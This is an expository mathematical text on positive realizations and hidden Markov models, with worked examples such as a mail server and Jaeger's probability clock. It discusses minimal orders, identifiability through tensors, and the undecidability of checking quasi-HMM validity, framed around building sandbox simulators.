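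A minimal linear realization A, B, C of the response defines two cones. The reachability cone contains the states that non-negative inputs can produce from rest, which are all non-negative combinations of B, AB, A²B and so on. The observability cone contains the states from which every future reading is non-negative. *Minimal Positive Realizations* (Benvenuti and Farina, 2003) credits Ohta, Maeda and Kodama with the theorem that a positive realization exists if and only if some cone K with finitely many edges contains the reachability cone, lies inside the observability cone, and is invariant, meaning that A maps it into itself.

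Such a cone gives a positive realization with one state per edge. A maps each edge to a vector in K, which is a combination of the edges with non-negative weights, and these weights form a column of the new A. B is also a combination of the edges with non-negative weights, and these weights form the new B. Applying C to each edge gives the entries of the new C, which are non-negative because K lies inside the observability cone.

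If the constant is fixed at 1, the website example can be drawn in two dimensions. The reachable states are then 24 points on a circle, and K is a polygon that contains them. Without fading, A rotates the polygon by 15 degrees and must map it into itself. Rotation preserves area, so A must map the polygon exactly onto itself, and the number of corners must be a multiple of 24. With a loss of 10% an hour, A also shrinks the polygon, and seven corners are enough.

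The smallest number of edges is an upper bound on the positive order, but the two can differ when a system has several inputs and outputs. Benvenuti gives an example, due to Förster and Nagy, with linear order 4, positive order 5 and six edges on the only suitable cone. The survey leaves open whether the two numbers are always equal for systems with one input and one output.

### Three poles, any number of states

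The positive order can be large even when the eigenvalues cause no trouble. Benvenuti and Farina describe a family of responses, one for each whole number N from 4 upwards:

hₖ = 1 − 25·0.4^(k+3−N) + 75·0.2^(k+3−N).

The poles are 1, 0.4 and 0.2 for every N, so the linear order is always 3. A diagonal matrix with these three entries is non-negative. For N = 4 the readings are 51, 6, 0, 0, 0.48, 0.768 and so on, and every reading after the two zeros is positive. Raising N by one adds a larger reading at the front, so N = 5 gives 313.5, 51, 6, 0, 0 and so on. The two zeros are always at k = N − 1 and k = N.

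For N = 4, suppose that three states were enough. The realization would then have the same order as the smallest linear one, so the two would differ only by a change of coordinates, and the three states would correspond to the three edges of a suitable cone K. This cone contains B, AB, A²B and A³B. With no further input, these states give the following readings:

| State | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
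|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 51 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| A²B | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.768 |
| A³B | 0 | 0.48 | 0.768 | 0.902 |

The states B, AB and A²B each give two zero readings in a row. In this three-dimensional system, two zeros in a row at known times determine the state up to a scale factor. If one of these states were the sum of two states in the observability cone, neither of those two could give a negative reading, so both would give zero at the same two times and would be multiples of the original state. B, AB and A²B therefore lie on edges of the observability cone, and also on edges of K, which lies inside it. Their zeros come at different times, so these are three different edges, and K has no others.

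But K must be invariant, so A³B must be a combination of B, AB and A²B with non-negative weights. The first reading of A³B is 0, while those of B and AB are 51 and 6, so B and AB must have zero weight. A³B would then have to be a multiple of A²B, which is impossible because the second reading is 0 for A²B and 0.48 for A³B. Three states are therefore not enough.

Benvenuti and Farina also give a positive realization with four stores. One unit enters store 1, then moves to store 2 and then to store 3. At each step, about 1.9% of store 3's content moves to store 4, and about 49.9% of store 4's content returns to store 1. The reading is 51 times store 1's content plus 6 times store 2's content. The two zeros in the reading occur because the unit has left stores 1 and 2 and none of it has returned yet.

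Benvenuti and Farina report that the positive order is at least N for general N. *An efficient algorithm for positive realizations*, by Czaja, Jaming and Matolcsi, shows that it is exactly N by starting from the four-state realization and adding one state for each extra reading at the front. So a system with three real poles can require any number of states.

When Czaja and colleagues change the coefficient of the 0.2 term by a small enough amount, no reading is zero, but the positive order is still at least N/2. The readings in the original family also span an extreme range. For N = 24, the first is about 7 × 10¹⁵ and the twenty-third is 0. Few quantities in a sandbox will behave like that, so the daily cycle is probably the more practical warning.

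### Why factorizing the Hankel matrix is not enough

The linear order is the rank of the Hankel matrix, which is also the smallest inner size of a factorization of that matrix. The non-negative rank is the smallest inner size when neither factor may have negative entries. A positive realization with n states gives a non-negative factorization of inner size n, so the non-negative rank is a lower bound on the positive order. This bound is hard to compute in general, and the positive order can be larger.

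Benvenuti and Farina's example is a response that repeats 10, 8, 6, 8 for ever. Its poles are 1, i and −i. The linear order is 3, and by the Perron–Frobenius theorem the positive order is 4. The Hankel matrix repeats a single four-by-four block, with rows (10, 8, 6, 8), (8, 6, 8, 10), (6, 8, 10, 8) and (8, 10, 8, 6). This block is the product of

P = [[5, 3, 3], [4, 2, 6], [3, 5, 5], [4, 6, 2]] and Q = [[2, 1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1, 0], [0, 0, 1, 1]].

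The non-negative rank is therefore 3, one less than the number of states.

The rows of Q look like the futures of three states, and each row of P mixes them into the right readings for one past, but P and Q do not provide a way to get from one step to the next. If a state's future is 2, 1, 0, 1 repeated, then one step later it must be 1, 0, 1, 2 repeated. The only mixture of the three rows that gives this sequence has weights 1/2, −1/2 and 3/2, and a non-negative matrix cannot contain −1/2. Benvenuti and Farina add the condition that each future, shifted by one step, must be a non-negative mixture of the futures. The smallest inner size that satisfies this condition is the positive order.

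### What is settled and what is hard

Farina, partly with Anderson, Deistler and Benvenuti, solved the existence problem in 1996. If the response is non-negative and has a single dominant pole, it has a positive realization of some finite order. If it has several, the test splits the response into every second reading, or every third and so on, and repeats this until each piece has a single dominant pole. A response has a positive realization exactly when the splitting succeeds. Checking the original dominant poles alone could miss a problem. Benvenuti and Farina's tutorial gives an example that includes the case

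hₖ = 1 + (−1)^(k−1) + 0.9^(k−1)·(1 + cos(k−1)) + 0.4^(k−1).

The dominant poles are 1 and −1, which a non-negative matrix can have. But at every even k the first two terms cancel, which leaves the irrational cycle dominant, so no positive realization exists.

When a non-negative response has order 1 or 2, as in the heated room, its positive order equals its linear order. For order 3 with distinct real poles, Benvenuti's survey gives exact conditions in most cases, and they need only the first three readings. With poles 1, 0.4 and 0.2 and first readings of 51 and 6, three states are enough only if the third reading is at least 6²/51, or about 0.71. In the example above it is 0, so three states are not enough. When the survey was written, the problem was still open for a dominant pole accompanied by a complex pair, or by a positive pole and a negative pole of larger magnitude.

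Beyond order 3, the known results are mostly bounds on the number of states. One lower bound uses the fact that the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which can't be negative here. The poles 1, −0.8 and −0.4 add up to −0.2, so the matrix needs at least one more eigenvalue, and therefore one more state. In *A lowerbound on the dimension of positive realizations*, Nagy and Matolcsi (2003) derived a lower bound for responses that are zero at some step k₀ and positive at every later step. It grows like √(2k₀/3). Czaja and colleagues improved it to k₀/(n − 1), where n is the linear order, for positive real poles and realizations that come from cones.

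Upper bounds on the positive order come from constructions, some of which use far more states than others. For a fourth-order response built from a low-pass filter, the general method of 1996 produces 48 states, while the method by Czaja and colleagues needs 7. For a tenth-order response in Benvenuti's survey, the best bounds place the positive order between 13 and 17.

Taghavian and Sjölund's *Minimal positive Markov realizations* (2025) still describes minimality as an open problem, even for order 3. They look for a rule that computes each reading from earlier ones using only non-negative coefficients. For the website, one such rule is that each reading equals the one 24 hours before. The number of states equals the number of steps the rule looks back. Linear programming, a fast, standard optimization method, finds the shortest rule, which gives an upper bound on the positive order. The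 bound is exact for third-order responses with a complex pair of poles if the pair's angle is a rational multiple of π and its absolute value is close enough to that of the dominant pole. The method doesn't apply directly to responses with two or more positive poles, such as Benvenuti and Farina's family.

*The Complexity of Minimal Positive Realization* (Liu, 2026) shows that finding the smallest positive realization is hard in general. For any fixed number of states, the entries of the unknown matrices must satisfy a finite list of polynomial equations and inequalities, because matching enough early readings forces all later ones to match. A program could therefore in principle try 3 states, then 4, then 5, until it finds a positive realization, if one exists. But Liu proves that the question at each step is complete for the existential theory of the reals, which means it is as hard as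 deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as any in NP. The question is just as hard when the system has one input and one output, its response fades to zero, and some positive realization is guaranteed to exist. Even deciding whether non-negativity adds any states is this hard, so a fast general test is unlikely.

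The proof uses responses of linear order m that stay at zero until step m. Non-negative flows can't cancel, so every route from input to output must take at least m steps. With only m stores, the shortest route must pass through all of them in a chain. Only the flows within a store or back along the chain can still vary, and their weights must reproduce the rest of the response. Liu encodes a system of equations in the response so that suitable non-negative weights exist exactly when the equations have a solution.

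## An ordinary hidden Markov source: finding the smallest model from its output

A hidden Markov model is similar to the positive systems of the last section, but it has one non-negative matrix for each symbol instead of a single matrix A, and its probabilities must add up to 1. For almost all HMMs, a table of string probabilities and some linear algebra are enough to find the smallest HMM, even though the smallest positive realization is so hard to find.

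Suppose a sandbox has to imitate a mail server that answers each request fast (f) or slowly (s). The real server is either quiet or loaded. It is slow on 10% of requests when quiet and on 50% when loaded. After each request it stays in its present condition with probability 0.75 and otherwise switches, so in the long run it spends half its time in each. The builder of the sandbox knows none of this. What the builder has is the long-run probabilities of short strings of replies:

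| Past | then f | then s | then ff | then fs | then sf | then ss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.378 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.068 |
| s | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.132 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

### The quasi-HMM algorithm

The first two columns of numbers form a corner H of the Hankel matrix. The next two form a shifted table H(f), with the same pasts and futures but a fast reply between them, and the last two form H(s). The algorithm for finding the smallest quasi-HMM is Ho and Kalman's, with one shifted table per symbol. The builder makes H large enough for its rank to reach the final value r, factors it into P·Q as before, and solves H(x) = P·M(x)·Q for each symbol's matrix M(x). The sum of P's rows is the starting state, and multiplying a state by the sum of Q's columns gives a probability.

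Huang and colleagues trace the core idea to a 1992 paper by Ito, Amari and Kobayashi and say that others have rediscovered it many times. They factor H by singular value decomposition, but any factorization of inner size r works.

For the server, H has determinant 0.02, so its rank is two. Let P be H itself and Q the identity. Then M(x) is H⁻¹·H(x), which gives

M(f) = [[0.825, 0.175], [−0.225, 0.225]] and M(s) = [[0.025, −0.025], [0.575, 0.425]].

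The starting state is the row (0.7, 0.3), the chances of a fast and a slow reply. States are rows here, so each matrix multiplies from the right. Multiplying by M(s) three times gives (0.19, 0.11), then (0.068, 0.042), then (0.02585, 0.01615). The last number, 0.01615, is the exact probability of four slow replies in a row, even though the builder's table stops at three replies. The same matrices give the probability of a string of any length.

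Vidyasagar proves that this works for every stationary process of finite rank, and that any two quasi-HMMs of order r differ only by a change of coordinates. But the builder has to know that the rank has stopped growing. Vidyasagar cites a theorem of Sontag that no algorithm can decide from a description of a process whether its Hankel matrix has finite rank.

Because two entries are negative, the builder has a quasi-HMM and not yet a pair of hidden conditions. This is only an inconvenience when the probabilities are exact, but when they are estimated, small errors in the matrices may give some long string a negative probability, which cannot happen in a true HMM.

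### The search for a true HMM

Mathematicians were studying which hidden chains could produce a given output well before HMMs were used for speech. In *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, Blackwell and Koopmans (1957) considered a four-state chain in which an observer sees only 0 for two of the states and 1 for the other two. They proved that, apart from some exceptional cases, the probabilities of eight strings of at most four symbols determine the whole output process.

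The mail server fits this description if each state records both the server's condition and its reply, which makes four states. The exceptional cases require P(ff)² = P(f)·P(fff) or P(fs)² = P(s)·P(fsf). Neither equation holds here, since the two sides are 0.2601 and 0.2646 in the first and 0.0361 and 0.0366 in the second. Eight numbers therefore fix the output. A four-state transition matrix has twelve free entries, so a family of chains must share that output.

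Gilbert extended the analysis in 1959 to any number N of states and D of symbols. His lower bound on N is the sum of the ranks of the full shifted tables H(x), one for each symbol x. For the server both ranks are two, so a chain whose state determines the reply needs at least four states, while an HMM whose replies are random given the state needs only two. Gilbert also showed that the probabilities of strings of length 2(N − D + 1) always determine the rest of the process, and that some chains require strings that long.

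These results assume that a finite chain exists. *Realization of Stochastic Systems* (Arbib, 1967) reports that Heller found an exact condition for this in 1965. Heller treated a process as an algebraic object called a stochastic module. *Some Properties of an Algebraic Representation of Stochastic Processes* (Holland, 1968) later related the properties of these modules to familiar ones such as stationarity. Heller's condition, which resembles the cone theorem for positive systems, requires a cone with finitely many edges that every symbol's matrix maps into itself. Finite rank does not guarantee such a cone, and the next case is a source of rank three that has none.

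Anderson thought the cone condition was more "a restatement of the problem than a solution of it", since no standard method could find the cone or show that there was none. Anderson (1999), in *The Realization Problem for Hidden Markov Models*, used recent results on positive linear systems to construct the cones. Vidyasagar objects that this construction assumes the process has an HMM, and notes that the resulting HMM is usually much larger than the original.

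Vidyasagar therefore looked for conditions on the process alone. The process must have finite rank and be α-mixing, which means that events far apart in time are almost independent. It must also be ultra-mixing, which means that an early part of the string can be guessed from the next l symbols almost as well as from the entire future, with a gap that shrinks to zero as l grows. A process with these three properties and one technical condition has an HMM. Conversely, the output of an HMM has all three properties if the HMM satisfies a consistency condition and another technical condition. By 2011 Vidyasagar had shown that both technical conditions hold for an open dense set of HMMs, so the conditions are nearly necessary and sufficient. They exclude some processes a sandbox might need, such as a strictly repeating daily cycle, which has an HMM but is not α-mixing because events many days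 apart remain dependent.

Vidyasagar's theorem also doesn't bound the number of states, which can depend on how often the agent looks. In *Functions of Finite Markov Chains* (1963), Dharmadhikari considered mixing processes for which Gilbert's sum of ranks is finite. If an observer sees only every m-th symbol and m is large enough, a chain whose number of states equals that sum produces what the observer sees. Dharmadhikari constructed an example in which no chain of that size produces the full process. A sandbox for an agent that checks its mail once a day might therefore need fewer states than one for an agent that checks every minute.

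In 2010, Finesso, Grassi and Spreij wrote in *Two-step Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Algorithm for the Approximate Realization of Hidden Markov Models* that there was still no algorithm for exact realization.

### Why three-way tables fix the hidden states

A table of pasts and futures cannot identify the hidden states, because its factorization is not unique. If H = P·Q, then H is also (P·R)·(R⁻¹·Q) for any invertible matrix R. Requiring non-negative factors removes some of the choices but usually leaves many. For instance, the server's pair probabilities also fit a machine with one state that always replies fast and one that always replies slowly, if it stays in the fast state with probability 0.51/0.7 and in the slow state with probability 0.11/0.3. The difference first appears in runs of three replies, where this machine gives fff a probability of about 0.372 instead of the correct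 0.378.

Huang and colleagues get around this with a three-way table, or tensor, whose directions are the past, the present symbol and the future. Once the present state m is known, the three are independent, so

P(p, x, f) = Σₘ P(p given m)·P(x and m)·P(f given m).

Fixing the present symbol x gives a flat slice of this table, which is the shifted table H(x) from before. Each slice is a product B·D(x)·A, where column m of B holds the chances of the pasts given state m, row m of A holds those of the futures, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with the entries P(x and m). The useful fact is that B and A are the same in every slice. Multiplying one slice by the inverse of another therefore cancels A:

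H(f)·H(s)⁻¹ = B·D(f)·D(s)⁻¹·B⁻¹.

The columns of B are eigenvectors of the matrix on the left, which the builder can compute. When the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors are unique apart from their order and scale. The scale is fixed because the probabilities in each column of B must add up to 1. The order only determines how the states are numbered.

For the server, the matrix on the left is [[13.8, −19.2], [3.2, −3.8]]. Its eigenvalues, 9 and 1, are the odds of a fast reply in the two hidden conditions, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. The eigenvectors, scaled to sum to 1, are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). They give the chances, in each condition, that the previous reply was fast or slow. Repeating the calculation with pasts and futures exchanged gives the chances for the next reply, which for this server are the same. If the quiet server stays quiet with probability q, its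 next reply is fast with probability 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives q = 0.75. The same equation with 0.6 gives a probability of 0.25 that a loaded server becomes quiet. The builder has recovered the whole hidden mechanism from the probabilities of three replies in a row.

With more symbols, Huang and colleagues replace the two slices with two random mixtures of all the slices, and with more states they use longer pasts and futures. The general guarantee comes from a theorem of Kruskal. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest r for which every r columns are linearly independent, and the theorem says that the decomposition into k products is unique if the Kruskal ranks of the three factors add up to at least 2k + 2. If the past and future factors each have Kruskal rank k, the present factor needs only Kruskal rank 2, so two symbols can be enough to separate any number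 of states, as long as no two states have the same output probabilities. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (Tune, Nguyen and Roughan, 2013) had already linked identifying an HMM's parameters to the uniqueness of such decompositions.

Two states with the same output probabilities cannot always be merged into one, although Huang and colleagues say they can. A server that is slow on exactly every third request needs three states, two of which always produce fast replies. If the builder merges those two, the sandbox no longer records whether another fast reply is due before the slow one. The tensor method fails on this server because the two states have the same output probabilities, so the eigenvectors are no longer unique.

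Such cases have measure zero among all HMMs, so a statement about generic HMMs may ignore them, but they are common in practice. Any HMM can be rewritten so that each state emits only one symbol, as in the four-state version of the mail server. If the rewritten chain has more states than symbols, some states must share an output. Ohta (2020), in *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition*, points out that the tensor method does not solve the problem of finding the smallest HMM for this important class. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) reports that earlier work offered only partial solutions for HMMs in which states share an output distribution.

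### How long the strings must be

A Hankel matrix whose pasts have length n has at most dⁿ rows, where d is the number of symbols. Its rank can reach k only if dⁿ is at least k, so n must be at least log_d(k). Huang and colleagues prove that, for generic HMMs, n above 8⌈log_d(k)⌉ is enough to find both the smallest quasi-HMM and the smallest HMM, where the brackets mean rounding up. The strings have length 2n + 1, with n symbols on each side of the present one, and the running time is polynomial in d and k.

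The constant 8 is probably an artefact of the proof. Huang and colleagues also tested every pair with 2 ≤ d ≤ k < 3000 numerically, found that n = ⌈log_d(k)⌉ was enough each time, and conjecture that it always is. The test needs only one random HMM for each pair, because the determinants that show full rank are polynomials in the HMM's parameters, and a polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero almost everywhere. One success therefore establishes the result for almost all HMMs of that size. The test is especially important for small alphabets, since the written proof assumes at least about 475 symbols.

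For a source with 1,000 states and two symbols, n = 10 suffices, and the builder needs the probabilities of strings of 21 symbols. An earlier generic guarantee, by Allman, Matias and Rhodes, required strings of 1,999 symbols. The number of strings doubles with each extra symbol, so the calculation would be impossible at that length. A table of pasts and futures of length ten has about a million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

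In a severe exception described by Huang and colleagues, an HMM built on a noisy parity calculation needs strings about as long as the chain itself. This example comes up again in the case of the long delay. A milder exception is an HMM whose transition matrix lacks full rank. Its past and future factors may never reach rank k, however long the strings. A different tensor algorithm handles some of these HMMs if they have at least as many symbols as states.

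### Why the smallest singular value decides the data needed

The results on string length assume exact probabilities. A builder who has to estimate them from logs needs to know how many logs to collect. For the quasi-HMM algorithm, Huang and colleagues show that it is enough to have

C·k⁶·d⁴ / (ε⁴·σₖ⁸) · log(2k⁴d²/η)

independent strings, where ε is the permitted error in the matrices, η the permitted chance of failure and C a constant. The remaining quantity, σₖ, is the smallest nonzero singular value of the Hankel matrix. Everything except σₖ is either under the builder's control or a moderate power of the size of the problem. Because of the eighth power, a σₖ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a hundred million.

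This sensitivity arises because the algorithm inverts H. For the server, σ₂ is about 0.034, so the inverse can magnify an error in the string frequencies by a factor of up to 29. The determinant of H, which equals the covariance between neighbouring replies, is only 0.02, and it is the only sign in H of a second state. With 100 independent pairs of replies, the sampling error in this covariance is also about 0.02, so the builder could easily conclude that one state is enough. A few thousand pairs would remove most of the doubt.

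If the two conditions are more alike, with the server slow on 28% of requests when quiet and 32% when loaded, the covariance falls to 0.0002 and σ₂ becomes about a hundred times smaller. The builder then needs roughly 10⁴ times as many pairs to notice the second state, but the formula grows by a factor of about 10¹⁶. So σₖ correctly indicates which sources are hard to learn, but the bound on the data needed is far too high, at least for a source this simple. The formula also guarantees accurate matrices, which is more than the sandbox needs if the string probabilities are already close.

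The sample size is polynomial in k, d and 1/σₖ, but 1/σₖ may be enormous, so the word "polynomial" can mislead. Huang and colleagues found HMMs for which σₖ stays above a constant and others for which it is arbitrarily small. They left the relation between σₖ, the parameters and the string length to future work. Generic HMMs are all learnable in the sense that σₖ is not zero, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular one can be learned in a practical amount of time.

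A small σₖ is at least partly helpful to the builder, because removing a state that barely affects the string probabilities will make little difference to the agent. Finesso and colleagues tested this kind of reduction on two sources with four states and two symbols. Their method approximates the Hankel matrix by a product of two non-negative matrices of a chosen inner size, then fits the transition probabilities of an HMM with that many states. They measured the result by its divergence from the source, an average log-ratio of probabilities that is zero only for an exact match. With two states instead of four, the divergence was about 10⁻⁷ for one source and 10⁻⁶ for the other. An agent would probably have to see hundreds of thousands of strings to have much chance of noticing the replacement.

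The same experiment shows that the exact order can matter little. For the first source, the best product of inner size two had a divergence of 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ from the true Hankel matrix. By Pinsker's inequality, the entries of two tables that close differ by at most about 0.00011 in total, so σ₃ and σ₄ cannot exceed that figure. This makes 1/σ₄⁸ larger than 10³¹. For the formula to guarantee that all four states are learned, a builder would need more data than the world's computers could store, and the sandbox would hardly improve. The first step of the approximate method can stop at a local optimum, but in these experiments the final divergences had the same order of magnitude from every random start.

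### Different chains with the same output

The tensor method recovered the server's two conditions because it assumed that the reply and the next move are independent once the condition is known. Vanluyten, Willems and De Moor (2008), in *Equivalence of state representations for hidden Markov models*, call an HMM with this independence a Moore model. In their more general Mealy model, a state draws the symbol and the next state together, so the two may be correlated. Every Moore model can be converted to a Mealy model with the same number of states, but converting a Mealy model to a Moore model may need extra states.

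Under the Mealy definition the server has many equivalents. Keep state 1 as the quiet server, and let a new state 2 stand for a server that is quiet with probability 1/6 and loaded with probability 5/6. Rewriting the probabilities in terms of these two states gives a different chain:

| Chain and state | f, to 1 | f, to 2 | s, to 1 | s, to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
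| Original, 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| New, 1 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| New, 2 | 0.1467 | 0.42 | 0.0533 | 0.38 |

The original chain stays in either state with probability 0.75. The new chain stays in state 1 with probability 0.7 and in state 2 with probability 0.8, so it spends 40% of its time in state 1 and 60% in state 2. Every string keeps its probability. For example, two slow replies in a row still have probability 0.11. Replacing the share of 1/6 with any other share up to 1/4 also gives a valid chain.

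The new chain is not a Moore model, because from state 2 it moves to state 1 with probability 0.26 after a fast reply but 0.12 after a slow one. Vanluyten and colleagues prove that a Moore model is unique up to relabelling under three conditions: no quasi-HMM of lower order gives the same output, all its states have different output probabilities, and its transition matrix has full rank. The original server meets all three. They also show that if a Mealy model has as few states as the smallest quasi-HMM with the same output, its equivalents of the same order are exactly the models produced by changes of coordinates that keep every probability non-negative and every total equal to 1.

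A builder can check whether two chains are equivalent without comparing infinitely many strings by reducing each chain to its smallest quasi-HMM and looking for a change of coordinates that turns one into the other. Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1992), in *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom*, used linear algebra to solve this problem for chains whose state determines the symbol.

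The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to know what the real server is doing. An engineer who asked how often the server is in state 2 would get 50% from one chain and 60% from the other, and couldn't tell from any log of replies which chain is the real one. A sandbox builder doesn't need to know and can use whichever chain is easier to run.

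## A source with three linear dimensions and no finite hidden Markov model

The mail server had both a small quasi-HMM and a small HMM, but a source can have the first without the second. Jaeger describes one such source, the "probability clock". Its Hankel matrix has rank three, but no HMM with finitely many states produces its output. Heller had found a slightly different version in 1965.

Suppose that every minute a machine logs *a* if it is still running or *b* if it has just restarted, and a sandbox has to imitate the log. The chance of a restart alternately rises and falls as the time since the last one grows.

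### Three numbers and a rotation

The clock's state consists of three numbers, which start at w = (0.75, 0, 0.25). The symbol a rotates the last two numbers by one radian, about 57 degrees, and halves all three. The symbol b turns any state into a multiple of w, so the clock starts again. With c = cos 1 ≈ 0.540 and s = sin 1 ≈ 0.841, the matrices are

T(a) = ½ · [[1, 0, 0], [0, c, s], [0, −s, c]],

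T(b) = [[0.375, 0.863, 0.232], [0, 0, 0], [0.125, 0.288, 0.077]].

Each column of T(a) + T(b) sums to 1, as a quasi-HMM requires. After t a's in a row the state is (0.75, 0.25 sin t, 0.25 cos t) divided by 2ᵗ, and adding up its entries gives

P(t a's in a row) = (3 + sin t + cos t) / (4 · 2ᵗ).

Dividing each of these probabilities by the one before gives the chance of another a:

| a's since the last b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
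|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another a | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.308 | 0.369 | 0.731 | 0.792 | 0.599 | 0.436 |

A full turn takes 2π steps, or about 6.28, so the chances rise and fall roughly every six steps but never repeat exactly.

The linear dimension is easy to check. Schönhuth and Jaeger, in *Characterization of ergodic hidden Markov sources*, prove that if a source has dimension at most n, the part of the Hankel matrix with pasts and futures of up to n − 1 symbols has the same rank as the whole matrix. The clock has dimension at most three, so two symbols on each side are enough. Using the empty string, a and aa as both pasts and futures gives a 3 × 3 matrix with a determinant of about −0.00088, which is nonzero, so the rank is three.

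The starting vector does not work for every rotation angle. If the rotation were two radians instead of one, the same vector would give P(aa) = 0.099 and P(aaa) = 0.115, so the string aab would have probability −0.016. Jaeger (2012), in *An improved probability clock*, reports that Mingjie Zhao noticed this problem, which had gone undetected for years in a much-cited example. The original vector works for any angle whose cosine is at least 1/8, which includes one radian. Jaeger's replacement, (0.9, 0, 0.1), works for every angle.

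### Why no finite HMM produces the clock

Under Jaeger's version of Heller's cone criterion, a quasi-HMM has an equivalent finite HMM exactly when some cone K with finitely many edges meets three conditions. K contains the starting state, every symbol's matrix maps K into itself, and no state in K has entries that sum to a negative number. The edges of K become the hidden states of the HMM, as in the cone theorem for positive systems.

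Conversely, every finite HMM gives such a cone. The HMM's state is a list of non-negative numbers, and the lists that are also linear combinations of reachable states form a cone with finitely many edges. A linear map carries this cone into the clock's three coordinates, where it still has finitely many edges.

Now suppose the clock had such a cone K. Rescaling a state does not take it out of a cone, so T(a) acts on K as a rotation around the first axis. Any state in K can therefore be rotated by any whole number of radians without leaving K, and these angles come arbitrarily close to every direction. If the last two numbers of a state were large compared with the first, one of these rotations would make the sum of its numbers negative. The first number must therefore be at least √2 times the length of the vector formed by the other two. Fixing the first number at 1 then reduces K to a bounded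 polygon.

The polygon contains the starting state, which lies at distance 1/3 from the centre. A point of the polygon farthest from the centre must be a corner. A turn of one radian keeps that point in the polygon and at the same distance, so it lands on a corner again. Because π is irrational, repeated turns never bring the point back to where it began, so the polygon would need infinitely many corners. This contradicts the assumption that K has finitely many edges.

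A round cone does satisfy every other condition. Its cross-section is a disc of radius 1/3, which rotation leaves unchanged, and T(b) sends every state in it to a non-negative multiple of w. The clock therefore never gives a string a negative probability, even though the round cone doesn't provide a finite HMM.

Three is the smallest dimension in which this can happen. Jaeger points out that in two dimensions every such cone has finitely many edges, so every quasi-HMM of order two has an equivalent HMM.

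If the angle is p/q of a full turn, with p/q in lowest terms, the table of chances repeats every q steps. An HMM can then use one hidden state for each count of a's since the last b, with the count going back to zero after q. It needs at least q states, for the same reason that a 24-hour cycle needs 24 stores. Rounding one radian to 7/44 of a turn gives a source that needs 44 states, and the closer fraction 113/710 gives one that needs 710. Both sources still have linear dimension three.

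### Running the clock in a sandbox

A program can run the clock by Jaeger's procedure for quasi-HMMs, storing only three numbers. Rounding errors have little time to build up, since a b resets the state after 1.9 symbols on average. So the number of states in the smallest HMM is not a lower limit on the size of every useful simulator. (Strictly, a computer with finite memory is itself a finite-state machine, so its output can match the clock's only up to rounding.)

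The program could also store only the number of a's since the last b and look up the chance that the next symbol is an a. This is an HMM with infinitely many states, but it almost never visits most of them. In the long run the count is 0 about 52% of the time and 1 about 29% of the time, so recording it takes about 1.8 bits on average.

The impossibility result also applies only to runs of unlimited length. In a test of N symbols, the count is at most N − 1 before any draw, so an HMM with N states can match the clock exactly for the whole test.

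A builder who accepts a small error needs far fewer states. Suppose an HMM counts a's up to 20 and then stays at 20 until the next b. It has 21 states and gives the exact probabilities until a run of 20 a's occurs, which happens after any given reset with probability about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶. Over 10,000 symbols, the total variation distance d from the true clock is therefore at most about 0.005, and each extra state roughly halves the error. A run long enough to contain any evidence of the difference would occur on average only once in nearly two million symbols.

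Jaeger estimates that an HMM needs at least six states to approximate the source reasonably well, about one for each step of a full turn. A single state that returns to itself gives a run a constant chance of continuing, so an HMM needs a chain of states to make that chance fall and then rise.

The clock is relatively easy to approximate with a finite HMM because b resets it so often. If resets were rare, long runs would be common, and the HMM would need many more states to track them with the same accuracy. A sandbox designer needs to know how quickly the error falls as states are added, which can't be inferred from the fact that no finite HMM is exact.

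### Checking a quasi-HMM

A builder might prefer a quasi-HMM to a long chain of states because it can be more compact, as the probability clock shows. But it is hard to know whether a given set of matrices is valid, meaning that it never assigns a negative probability to a string. Estimation errors can break this condition, and Zhao and Jaeger (2009) report in *Norm Observable Operator Models* that learned models typically give negative values for some rare strings.

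No algorithm can check validity in general. Zhao and Jaeger credit this result to Wiewiora, who proved it for quasi-HMMs in 2008. In *Rational stochastic languages*, Denis and Esposito prove a closely related result for models of strings that end. Such a model is valid if no string has a negative value and the values of all strings add up to 1. A program can check the sum in polynomial time, but no algorithm can check in general that none of the values are negative.

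Their proof starts from the undecidable problem of whether a machine that accepts words with certain probabilities accepts some word with probability below a threshold λ. Subtracting λ from the acceptance probability gives a matrix formula that is negative for exactly those words. Denis and Esposito then divide by a number that grows exponentially with the length of the word, which makes the sum over all words finite without changing any sign. A validity test would therefore solve the original problem.

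The problem is undecidable even for models of moderate size. In *Matrix product operators and states*, Kliesch, Gross and Eisert (2014) studied matrix formulas from quantum physics that include string formulas of this kind as a special case. They use a puzzle in which each domino has one word on top and another below, and the player must find a sequence of dominoes, with repeats allowed, that spells the same text along both rows. With seven kinds of domino, no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists. They encode the puzzle in matrices of dimension six so that a sequence has a negative value exactly when it solves the puzzle. Rewriting the seven symbols, one for each domino, as strings of two symbols multiplies the dimension by seven, so the problem is undecidable for two symbols and dimension 42.

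Limiting the length of the strings makes the question decidable, because a program can try them all, but the question is still NP-hard. *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) finds that it stays NP-hard even when the test is allowed to miss violations smaller than a fixed tolerance.

A program that tries longer and longer strings will eventually find one with a negative probability if the model is invalid, but no program is guaranteed to confirm that a valid model is valid. A builder can sometimes prove validity by finding an invariant cone, such as the clock's round one, but no method finds one every time.

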